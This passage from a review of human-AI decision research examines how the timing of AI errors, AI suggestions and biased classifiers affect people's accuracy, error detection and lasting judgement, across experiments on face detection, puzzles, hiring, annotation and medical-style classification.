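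People also gave their rating only once, after the last image. Those shown a late mistake had just seen it, whereas those shown an early one had since seen 13 correct classifications. If trust drops after any error and then gradually recovers, as in the PNNL experiment, a single rating at the end will be lower after a late error even if an early error reduces trust more at the time. Some participants who began with a severe mistake in the social media setting described such a recovery. One first thought the AI was a bad tool but later considered it a "surprisingly really good AI tool".

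The recency effect in this experiment is compatible with the stronger response to early errors that Kahr and colleagues found, because this experiment measured people's trust at the end and theirs measured how people responded to the error. Neither study measured how many errors people would have caught afterwards.

### Showing people the AI's errors on purpose

If early errors make people more careful, a short demonstration of an AI's failures might be useful training. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested such a demonstration with 234 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. They judged two batches of ten reviews, answering before and after they saw the AI's advice. The AI was right about eight reviews in each batch.

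Between the batches, three of the four groups did a debugging exercise on eight other reviews. They said whether the AI's advice was correct, adjusted the words it had highlighted as its reasons, and then received feedback. The AI was right about only half of these reviews. One group saw the AI's correct advice first, another saw the wrong advice first, and the third saw a random order. The control group judged eight ordinary reviews without feedback.

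The table shows the results for the groups that did the exercise. The second and third rows cover only cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. The last row covers all the reviews in a batch.

| | All exercise groups, before | After | Wrong advice first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed | 34% | 28% | 39% | 29% |
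| Took the AI's advice when it was right | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |

People tended to follow the AI less after the exercise, but they were no better at resisting its wrong advice. The advice they stopped following was mostly good, and their accuracy fell. A designer who looked only at the first row might conclude that the exercise had made people more vigilant.

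Most of these changes could be due to chance. The fall in accuracy was significant in one test, but the overall fall in reliance was not. The order of the exercise also made no significant difference to reliance. The group that saw wrong advice first shows the largest drop, but it started from a higher level than the exercise groups as a whole, so some drop was likely anyway. He and colleagues see partial support for an order effect in how many people matched or beat the AI's accuracy in the second batch. There were 14 in the group that saw correct advice first and 9 in each of the other two exercise groups. But the control group had 11, and gaps this size easily arise by chance in groups of about 60.

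The exercise also understated the AI's accuracy, which was 50 per cent there and 80 per cent in the main task. Anyone who assumed the exercise was representative would have been reasonable to rely on the AI less.

### Correcting boxes around blurred faces

The best evidence on detection comes from two experiments by Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*. The researchers told 713 people that an image classifier had looked for human faces in photographs and drawn a box where it found one. The researchers had actually placed the boxes themselves, without a classifier.

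Each photograph contained one heavily blurred face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to where they thought the face was. Correct boxes fitted the face exactly. Some wrong boxes missed it completely, and others overlapped it by a quarter. The researchers had used pilot studies to sort the images into easy and hard ones. To encourage care, they offered £10 bonuses to three people drawn from those who got five randomly chosen images right.

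The researchers scored each answer in two ways. Accuracy was the share of the true face area that the participant's final box covered. Agreement was the share of the classifier's box that the participant's final box covered, so confirming the classifier's box gave an agreement of 1.

In the first experiment, 359 people reviewed the same 40 images in different orders. The classifier was right on 60 per cent of them overall. For one group its accuracy rose from 40 per cent in the first half to 80 per cent in the second, for another it stayed at 60 per cent, and for the third it fell from 80 to 40 per cent.

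| Average score | Bad start (40%, then 80%) | Steady (60%) | Good start (80%, then 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, easy images | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Agreement with wrong boxes, hard images | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Trust and perceived accuracy, out of 7 | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

Overall accuracy was nearly the same in all three groups. The third row shows the clearest order effect: people who saw the errors early agreed less with wrong boxes on hard images. Pesenti and colleagues call this a small primacy effect, and it came mainly from boxes that partly covered the face, where people were probably least sure. Participants seem to have been unaware of the effect, since their ratings of the classifier hardly differed.

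These agreement scores can't be read as rates of undercorrection, because a participant who placed every box perfectly would still overlap a quarter of each partly wrong box and score about 0.13 on the hard images with wrong boxes. If we assume that people either accepted a wrong box or placed their own perfectly, scores of 0.19 and 0.24 correspond to accepting about 7 and 13 per cent of the wrong boxes. This estimate is rough because many people who moved a box on a hard image put it in the wrong place. There were only eight hard images with wrong boxes, so the difference is about half an image per person.

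The steady group, whose classifier was equally reliable throughout, makes it possible to separate the effect of a good start from that of a bad one. On hard images, people with a good start agreed with wrong boxes no more than the steady group did. Only people with a bad start differed from the steady group. Early errors may therefore have made people a little more careful, but there is no sign that early successes made them careless. People with a good start were also slightly more accurate on wrong boxes, scoring 0.70 compared with 0.67 in the steady group, although Pesenti and colleagues warn that this difference may be noise.

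The first experiment still can't isolate later error detection, because its scores cover the whole session. People with a bad start saw 12 of the 16 wrong boxes in the first half, while people with a good start saw 12 of them in the second half. The groups therefore differed in practice and tiredness when they saw most of the errors, as well as in their impression of the classifier.

### When the later errors are identical

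The second experiment removes this problem. Its 354 participants completed two sessions of 40 images. In the first, the classifier was right 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The researchers then told participants they were updating it with feedback from all users, and made them wait five seconds. In the second session, all three groups saw the same images in the same order, with 60 per cent of the boxes correct.

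| Average score in the second session | First session 40% right | First session 60% right | First session 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy on right boxes | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on wrong boxes | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Agreement on all images | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Trust and perceived accuracy, out of 7 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

The groups did not differ significantly in their agreement with the classifier or their ratings of it. They differed significantly only in how much their accuracy dropped from right boxes to wrong ones. The drop was largest among people whose first session had gone badly, the opposite of what we would expect if a good first session made people less vigilant. These people may have begun to rely on the classifier after seeing it improve. But the differences are only one or two hundredths, and Pesenti and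 colleagues again suggest that they may be noise.

It is less certain that the first session gave the groups different impressions of the classifier. To check this, Pesenti and colleagues compared agreement with the classifier during that session, which averaged 0.42, 0.57 and 0.70 in the three groups. But agreement would have risen across the groups even if participants had ignored the classifier, because anyone who finds the face will agree more often with a classifier that also finds it. Participants who placed every box perfectly would have scored about 0.51, 0.68 and 0.84, a slightly wider spread than the observed one. Participants also rated the classifier after the first session, and comparing those ratings would be a better check.

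Participants could also check whether a box was correct just by looking at the photograph. A reviewer of emissions figures can accept a number without opening the table, but participants here could hardly avoid seeing the evidence. By the rule for when a check is worth making, even people with a high opinion of the classifier had little reason to skip one that took almost no effort. The result is therefore better evidence about whether a first impression distorts judgement than about whether it makes people stop looking.

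### Why the cooking-video result may differ

These findings seem to conflict with the cooking-video experiment, in which Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw the AI perform well at first made more mistakes. That result may have been partly due to chance, but differences between the tasks could also help explain the conflict.

Pesenti and colleagues point out that participants in the 2021 experiment chose what to inspect. Somebody with a good impression of the AI could watch fewer videos, or stop searching once the AI had found a match. The face images came one at a time, and everyone had to look at each of them. A first impression could therefore change what people saw in the video task, but only how they judged the images in the face task. This explanation is plausible and fits the theory that complacent people look less, but no experiment has yet varied people's freedom to choose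 what they inspect while keeping everything else the same.

Participants could also move the boxes, whereas those in the 2021 study could not correct the AI. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 people reviewed a face detector over three rounds. Its accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent, fell from 90 to 70, or stayed constant. The direction of the change had no significant effect on trust, but correcting the detector lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. Making corrections might therefore keep reviewers wary even when the AI starts well.

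The follow-up gives this idea only modest support. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) kept the detector's accuracy at 80 per cent and compared people who redrew its boxes with people who only marked each output right or wrong. The analysis covered 107 people and reused some of the 2020 data. Those who redrew boxes had a worse view of how the detector had changed over time. The abstract also reports lower trust, but the experiment's test of trust found no significant difference. First impressions can also have no visible effect when people don't have to correct the AI. In the emissions experiment, the opening suggestions made almost no difference even to reviewers who could flag an error with one click.

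Difficulty is a better-supported explanation, because it made a difference within a single experiment. Pesenti and colleagues blurred the faces because they suspected that obvious errors would hide any order effect, and they found the effect only with hard images. This fits Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmatory bias, which applies best to ambiguous evidence. In the cooking task, some of the AI's errors were hard to notice. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the second face experiment also had hard images and showed no such effect.

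The second experiment, unlike the first, announced an update. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. That would be reasonable, since the old model's record is a poor guide to the new one. Even someone prone to strong first impressions might therefore have dropped them at the end of the first session. The cooking task included no such announcement.

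Honeycutt and colleagues tested the effect of such an announcement separately. They told some people that the detector would update between rounds, and others that their responses would only go to researchers for quality control. This made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy. But the detector performed equally well in every round, so the experiment couldn't test whether announcing an update makes people discard a misleadingly good or bad first impression. To find out, researchers could repeat the second face experiment and tell half of the participants that the classifier had stayed the same.

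## Whether seeing a suggestion is worse than seeing none

Everyone in the experiments on timing saw suggestions, so those experiments can't show whether people would have made fewer mistakes without them. Testing that requires a comparison group that does the same items without the AI.

On items where the AI is wrong, the harm is the error rate of people who saw the suggestion minus the error rate of people who didn't. On items where the AI is right, people who saw the suggestion should make fewer errors, and that difference is the benefit.

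### Weighing the gain against the loss

Suppose people working alone get 70 per cent of items right. With suggestions, they get 85 per cent right when the AI is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong. A right suggestion then raises accuracy by 15 percentage points, and a wrong one lowers it by 30. The table shows the results over 1,000 items.

| AI is right on | Correct answers with AI | Correct answers without AI | Difference |
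|---|---|---|---|
| 900 items | 805 | 700 | +105 |
| 667 items | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| 500 items | 625 | 700 | −75 |

The AI breaks even when the share of its suggestions that are right equals

loss ÷ (gain + loss)

which here is 30 ÷ 45, or two thirds. An experimenter who makes half of the suggestions wrong, so as to have enough errors to study, could therefore find that the AI made people worse, while an employer with similar staff and a better AI would find the opposite.

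The example assumes that people working alone are equally accurate on items the AI gets right and items it gets wrong. But the items the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, so researchers have to measure unaided accuracy on each kind separately.

The first of three preregistered experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) compared people who worked alone with people who could consult a chatbot. Both groups were given seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer comes to mind quickly but is wrong. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. The 121 people working alone got 45.8 per cent right. The 238 who could consult the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give the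 wrong one.

The gain from correct suggestions was about 25 points and the loss from wrong ones about 14, so the chatbot had to be right more than 36 per cent of the time to help overall. People would therefore have benefited even if it had been wrong somewhat more often than right, provided they kept using it in the same way. One reason is that unaided participants were wrong more than half the time, so there were more mistakes to fix than correct answers to spoil.

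The experiment also shows how much counting the wrong suggestions people follow can overstate the harm. When the chatbot was set to give wrong answers, participants consulted it on 53 per cent of puzzles and followed it on 80 per cent of those, or about 42 puzzles in every 100. But they made only 14 more mistakes per 100 puzzles than people working alone, so they would probably have got most of those 42 wrong anyway.

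Participants with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77 per cent on average, against 65 per cent without it), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who trusted AI more did worse when the chatbot was wrong, similar to the result on attitudes in the emissions experiment. Here too, the researchers measured trust rather than assigning it.

The effects are smaller in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. Their estimates imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when the AI was wrong, so the gains and losses would cancel out if the AI were right just under 50 per cent of the time. It was right 77 per cent of the time, so the advice improved accuracy by about 3 points overall. In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, the gains and losses cancelled out with an AI that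 was right 60 per cent of the time. The AI accuracy at which they cancel out differs between tasks, but it isn't close to what one would expect of a good AI in any of these cases.

Expertise may reduce the harm from wrong suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with Prolific participants on decisions about tutoring. On questions where the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made errors significantly more often than a control group that saw none. When shown only the AI's label, tutors were wrong on 66 per cent of these questions and Prolific participants on about 76 per cent. Without suggestions, tutors and Prolific participants did not differ significantly, so the tutors' advantage may have come more from resisting the AI than from being better at answering the questions.

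### When people could have said they didn't know

A reviewer who is unsure can often leave a box blank or ask a colleague, but many experiments make people give an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer. In five experiments, four of them preregistered, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose a language model that got almost all of these questions wrong.

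In most of the experiments, people could choose whether to ask the AI. In the last experiment, with 853 participants, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as in a review task. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining to answer. The last column of the table is the remainder after subtracting the published figures for right answers and for declining.

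| | Right | Declined to answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| AI, no money at stake | 7% | 1% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 39% | 34% |
| AI, money at stake | 14% | 7% | 79% |

With no money at stake, the AI lowered the share of right answers by 20 percentage points and raised the share of wrong ones by 54. An accuracy score that counted "I don't know" as a mistake would have shown only the 20-point drop, not the larger rise in wrong answers. On these averages, someone playing for money would lose about 39 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 4 cents without it.

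Financial incentives doubled the share of questions that people who saw the AI's answers got right. Unlike the bonus in the emissions experiment, the payment depended on every answer, and each question included a reminder of it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, since the advice was usually wrong. But people may have had good reason to expect better advice, because several stronger models often got most of these questions right when the researchers tried them. Collins raised the same objection to Rastogi and colleagues. The experiments show that a bad suggestion can be much worse than none, but they can't show how much a good one would have helped, because hardly any of the suggestions were right.

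### An unusual item after a run of ordinary ones

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports an older set of experiments, with 3,800 participants in total, that tested whether people notice when a model makes a large mistake. People on Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of flats in New York. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, of whom 252 worked without the model. Everyone practised on ten flats, learning the real price each time, and then priced twelve more.

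On the ten ordinary flats in the test, people who saw the model's prediction guessed closer to the real price than people who did not, though copying the model would have been more accurate still. The eleventh flat had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. On this flat, people who saw its prediction made larger errors than people who did not. The same happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to a tenth.

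The researchers suspect anchoring, and the result is consistent with it, but some people may not have noticed the odd combination of rooms. For an even stranger flat, which the researchers had invented, the model's price was too high, and people who could see its formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. In a later experiment, a message pointing out the unusual rooms led people to depart further from the model's price and largely removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

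The comparison with unaided people uses only one flat, because the invented one had no real price. In the first two experiments, the researchers always showed the unusual flats last, since people may trust a model less after seeing it fail. By then, participants had seen predictions for 20 ordinary flats, so their mistake could have come from the prediction on the screen, from trust built up by the earlier ones, or from both. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the unusual flat first.

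### When no single choice is wrong

In some tasks, a bad suggestion looks acceptable on its own. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. In each round, participants chose three of five applicants to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, two of them white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was there to disguise the study's purpose.

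The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations. According to the University of Washington, participants first chose without any recommendation. In three later rounds, the AI was neutral, moderately biased (at rates taken from real models) or severely biased (recommending candidates of only one race). Without AI, or with the neutral AI, people picked candidates of different races at equal rates. With a biased AI, they favoured whichever group it favoured, and when the bias was severe, they followed its recommendations up to about 90 per cent of the time.

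Everyone did the round without AI first, so this compares people's choices with and without AI rather than comparing randomly assigned groups. But practice or boredom would not shift people's choices towards whichever group the AI's recommendations favoured, whether white candidates or others. The recommendations are by far the most likely cause.

The experiment measures how far people follow an AI, not how well they detect its errors. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so nothing in their CVs contradicted the recommendation, and a person could defend each choice. The bias shows only across many decisions, so checking each shortlist more carefully would do little to expose it. An employer would have to compare the pattern of choices people make with the AI to the pattern without it.

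### Labels that are already filled in

People who label data for a living have a practical reason to want suggestions: correcting a label is usually quicker than writing one. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023) tested whether correcting suggestions lowers quality. Four annotators marked the grammatical structure of Czech sentences, starting from scratch on some texts and correcting the output of a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another, on others. Two annotators worked on each text with the parser's output and two without.

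When annotators had no other aids, they analysed 95.0 per cent of words correctly with the parser's output and 94.5 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. Mikulová and colleagues conclude that pre-annotation does not reduce quality, and they list several earlier studies that found it useful, including Fort and Sagot's 2010 experiment on labelling parts of speech.

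This is reassuring about the finished product but less so about error detection, because the published averages don't separate the words the parser got right from those it got wrong. In an earlier test on similar text, the parser got 91 per cent of words right.

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan came closer to testing this in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024). Professional translators marked the errors in German translations and scored each translation. Some had to find the errors themselves, while others started with an AI's marks, which they could remove, change or add to. The researchers spoiled some translations with nonsense that the AI left unmarked. Translators who had the AI's marks marked 71 per cent of these planted errors, compared with 56 per cent for those who didn't.

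This is the reverse of Skitka's flight simulator result, in which people with an aid missed more of the events that the aid failed to announce. The AI marked errors liberally, which may have led translators to look for more. But they may also just have marked more of everything, since they left an average of 1.6 marks per passage, compared with 0.5 for the unaided translators. They did worse on another measure, scoring the spoiled translation below the original 76 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for translators without marks.

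The translators made as many changes to the AI's marks at the end of the task as at the beginning, which is evidence against growing complacency. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports that the share of suggestions labellers accepted also hardly changed over time, going from 73 to 72 per cent in one group and from 68 to 69 in another. If the quality of the suggestions stayed constant, labellers could have accepted more wrong ones only if they also rejected more good ones.

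### Why agreement between reviewers can mislead

When nobody knows the right answers, labelling projects often judge quality by how often two people agree. Agreement is a poor measure of quality if both people have seen the same AI suggestions. If two people each label 85 of 100 items correctly and make different mistakes, they will agree on about 72 items. Suppose instead that both see suggestions from an AI that is wrong on 20 of the 100, and that each accepts three quarters of the wrong suggestions and gets everything else right. Each still labels 85 items correctly, but they now agree on between 92 and 93, including about 11 where both have accepted the AI's mistake.

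Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, showed how such shared mistakes inflate the accuracy scores of the software that caused them. Five trained students analysed 360 sentences by learners of English. For each sentence, one student corrected a fellow student's analysis, and two others each corrected the output of a different parser. The students did not know where the drafts came from. Both parsers scored about 82 per cent when measured against the version based on the human draft, but 89 and 88 per cent when measured against corrected versions of their own output.

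The remaining student then judged the places where the versions differed and preferred the version based on the human draft in 57 to 64 per cent of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. However, two people had worked on that version and only one on each of the others, so some of its advantage may come from the extra person rather than from the absence of a machine's suggestion.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 people assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. People who saw a language model's suggestions chose labels closer to the model's than a control group did. When the researchers treated those labels as the truth, the model's measured performance rose significantly, so labels made this way are a poor test of the model that suggested them. The shift doesn't prove that the labels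 got worse, since several themes could reasonably fit the same excerpt. The suggestions saved no time, although people who saw them felt that they understood the task better.

A better check is to compare people who saw the suggestions with people who didn't, as *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) did with expert annotators. Experts who saw suggestions agreed with the model more than unaided experts did, which is a sign of bias. But they agreed with unaided experts as much as unaided experts agreed with one another, so the bias does not seem to have changed their labels much.

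### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

If a suggestion does harm because people see it before they have thought about the item, having them answer first might help. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments on criminal cases. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants. Some saw an AI's assessment of guilt before making their own judgement, and others saw it afterwards. The assessment fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments made people less accurate, particularly when people saw them before making their own judgement.

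That difference is partly built into the design, because a judgement given before the AI's assessment appears is a judgement without AI. A manager would want to know whether the final decision improves once the person has seen both answers. Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments relevant to this. In one, by Green and Chen, people estimated the risk that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's estimate first or not at all. In the other, by Buçinca and colleagues, people chose which ingredient of a meal to replace. When the AI was wrong, those who had answered before seeing its suggestion did better and followed it less often, although they still followed some of its errors.

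Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw a related benefit in their third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated all the prices before learning there was a model. Seeing the model's formula no longer made people worse at correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggest that estimating first had led people to notice the unusual rooms. However, this compares separate experiments, and people in the third could also see their own earlier estimates when they made their final ones.

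A reviewer who has to answer before seeing the AI's answer does the whole job and then looks at the AI's answer as well, so she loses the large time saving that the Czech annotators had. Answering first also makes people less open to advice of any kind, which is partly why it protects them from bad advice. She may therefore keep her own answer when she shouldn't, as people often did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled.

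Berger and colleagues propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, the answer stands; if not, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides between them. Berger and colleagues estimated the results by recombining answers that people had already given. The procedure was about 4.5 points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

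When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person often made the same mistake as the AI and sided against the AI only 47 per cent of the time, whereas people who had answered correctly before seeing wrong advice kept their answer 80 per cent of the time. The overall improvement came from accepting right answers that people would otherwise have rejected. The break-even formula implies that the procedure is more accurate than advice only if the AI is right more than about 53 per cent of the time.

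## Whether the effect outlasts the AI

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic AI goes down for a morning, and doctors who have used it for months have to read scans without it. Their past use of the AI may still affect how they read those scans.

Most experiments on carryover test whether people can still do the task themselves, not whether they can catch mistakes in an answer they are given. The two abilities are related, since a doctor who can't recognise a tumour won't notice when an AI or a colleague misses one. But a reviewer could lose the habit of checking while keeping the skill, and a test of unaided work might not reveal that loss.

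### Four things that could carry over

A reviewer who has often seen the AI wrongly accept a certain kind of figure may accept it herself once the AI is gone. She may also have learned from the AI's suggestions which cues to rely on, and apply them to cases the AI never judged. She may be out of practice, or may never have learned the task, because the AI did the part that would have taught her. She may also put in less effort because the work seems dull without the AI.

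Each of these would leave a different pattern in the data.

| What carries over | Where the unaided mistakes appear | If the AI was always right |
|---|---|---|
| Copied errors | On the kinds of item the AI got wrong, in the same direction | No harm |
| Changed sense of cues | On new, similar items too, with fewer mistakes in the opposite direction | Judgement may improve |
| Lost practice | On anything the AI used to do, including items it got right | Harm is still possible |
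| Lower motivation | On all kinds of item, with more skipping or less time spent | Harm is still possible |

Lost practice and low motivation are the hardest explanations to tell apart. An experimenter could try paying more for accuracy, which might make a bored reviewer more careful but wouldn't make up for lost practice.

### Repeating a biased classifier's mistakes

The clearest evidence of copied errors comes from an invented medical task. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed people pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Participants had to diagnose a fictitious disease by judging which colour was in the majority. A fictitious AI classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly. The other ten had 40 per cent dark cells, and the AI always classified them as mostly dark.

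In one experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 199 people to classify the 60 samples with or without the AI. Everyone then classified another 25 without it. In another experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without, and the researchers randomised which came first.

Vicente and Matute later repeated the test with 243 people, some of whom never used the AI (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 2026). This time the AI was always wrong about samples with 60 per cent dark cells. Before using it, one of the two AI groups read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

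The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, AI then no AI (60 + 25 samples) | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, never had AI | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, AI then no AI (40 + 40 samples) | 37% | 33% |
| 2023, no AI then AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, AI then no AI, not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, AI then no AI, warned | 32% | 15% |
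| 2026, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had used the AI kept making the same mistakes as the AI after the researchers switched it off. People who practised alone on the first 40 samples made few mistakes on them, but once they had the AI, they were wrong as often as people who had started with it.

The mistakes were also specific to the kind of sample the AI had got wrong. In the 2026 experiment, the AI had correctly classified samples with 40 per cent dark cells, which were about as close to an even split as the ones it got wrong. In the second phase, people who had used the AI misclassified 6 to 8 per cent of these 40 per cent samples, compared with 13 per cent among people who had never had it. Lost practice or boredom should have made the AI's users worse on both kinds of sample.

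Noticing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to stop people from copying them. In the 2023 experiment where everyone used the AI in one phase, about 81 per cent of participants said they had detected errors in its recommendations. But after the practice samples, nobody told them whether their answers were correct, so anyone who disagreed with the AI could reasonably wonder whether they had missed something.

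Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the copying, because the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI. But the warned group did not differ significantly from the unwarned group either, and its 15 per cent was still more than twice the 6 per cent for people who had never had the AI. Another experiment in the same paper, with 198 participants, gives stronger evidence that the warning helped. After the AI was off, people who had read the warning misclassified about 14 per cent of the critical samples, compared with 28 per cent for those who had not, and the warning had a significant effect across the two phases.

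*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes a similar experiment from 2025 with 86 medical students. Some students first worked with an AI that was wrong about one class of difficult cases, while others worked without it, and then all of them worked alone. The paper uses the results to illustrate that the same AI can have different lasting effects depending on whether its guidance was right or wrong. It also cautions that the published significance tests treat each answer as independent even though every student gave many answers, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

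These experiments show that a biased AI can leave people with a wrong idea of what a diseased sample looks like. A person with that idea would probably approve the same mistake when reviewing somebody else's work, but none of the experiments tested this.

### Copied answers or a shifted rule

People might have remembered what the AI said about a certain kind of sample, or they might have changed their rule for what counts as "mostly dark". The second phase included some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never judged. In the 2023 experiment with 199 people, those who had used the AI put 58 per cent of these samples in the category the AI's bias favoured, compared with 43 per cent among those who had not. In the other 2023 experiment, the figures were 74 and 53 per cent.

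Vicente and Matute describe this as the bias spreading to new cases. A shifted rule would also produce this result. The AI behaved as if 40 per cent dark cells were enough to make a sample mostly dark, and anyone who adopts that rule must also call a sample with 50 per cent mostly dark. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* makes the related point that the AI's error amounts to a shifted decision threshold.

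The 2026 figures allow a rough check with signal detection theory. A "mostly dark" answer counts as a hit if 60 per cent of the cells are dark and a false alarm if 40 per cent are. In the second phase, d' was about 2.7 and c was −0.2 for people who had never had the AI, while d' was about 2.3 and c was 0.4 for people who had used it without a warning. The higher c means that the second group, like the AI, needed more dark cells to call a sample mostly dark, and they may also have become somewhat worse at telling the two kinds of sample apart, since their d' was lower. These estimates pool people who differed greatly in how often they repeated the AI's mistakes.

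Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people's own judgements can drift even when they answer before the AI does. Fifty participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but the AI called about 65 per cent of them sad. On each trial, participants answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their answer.

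Before they used the AI, participants called 49.9 per cent of the sets sad in their first answers. This rose to 51 per cent in the first block of trials with the AI and 61 per cent in the sixth. They gave these first answers before seeing the AI's answer to the same set, so they could not have been copying it. A separately recruited group that saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

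The AI was still in use throughout that experiment, so it shows that the AI's bias carried over from one item to the next but not whether it lasted after the AI was gone. Another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments comes closer to testing that. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men. They chose white men 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent afterwards, while a comparison group that saw abstract patterns went from 28 to 27 per cent. These choices had no right answer, so the experiment measured a shift in judgement rather than a loss of accuracy.

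An AI that explains itself may teach people more directly how it weighs information. In *Expl(AI)ned* (2023), Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz had people make decisions alone, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and an explanation of how much each piece of information had counted. One study used an investment game, and the other asked property professionals to price flats. The explanations changed how people weighed information, and this affected their behaviour in related tasks without the AI. People also adjusted their beliefs selectively, so existing misconceptions could persist. The experiments measured how people used information, and changes in this could make them better or worse at finding errors, depending on how well the AI weighed it.

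### How far the harm depends on the AI being wrong

People apparently copy an AI's errors only when it makes the same error repeatedly. Glickman and Sharot tested this with 120 people who watched a cloud of moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage moved to the right. After each estimate, they saw the answer of one of three algorithms. The accurate algorithm was always right. The biased one gave answers that were about 25 percentage points too high on average. The noisy one made errors that were just as large on average, but randomly too high or too low. Each participant worked with all three, in varying order.

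The table shows the quality of people's own estimates, which they gave before seeing the algorithm's.

| Percentage points | Alone, at the start | With the biased algorithm | With the noisy algorithm | With the accurate algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lean to the right | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Average size of error | 15.0 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 13.5 |

Only the biased algorithm shifted people's estimates significantly in one direction. The noisy one made errors just as large, but they had no consistent direction for people to learn. The accurate algorithm improved people's estimates, and in a follow-up with 50 people who used only that algorithm, the improvement grew over time. Even the biased algorithm did not increase the average size of people's errors, because their estimates were already imprecise.

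The algorithm's answer was the only feedback people received, so they learned from the biased algorithm as well as from the accurate one. Glickman and Sharot say that learning the bias can be considered perfectly rational if people believe the AI is better at the task than they are. But participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same.

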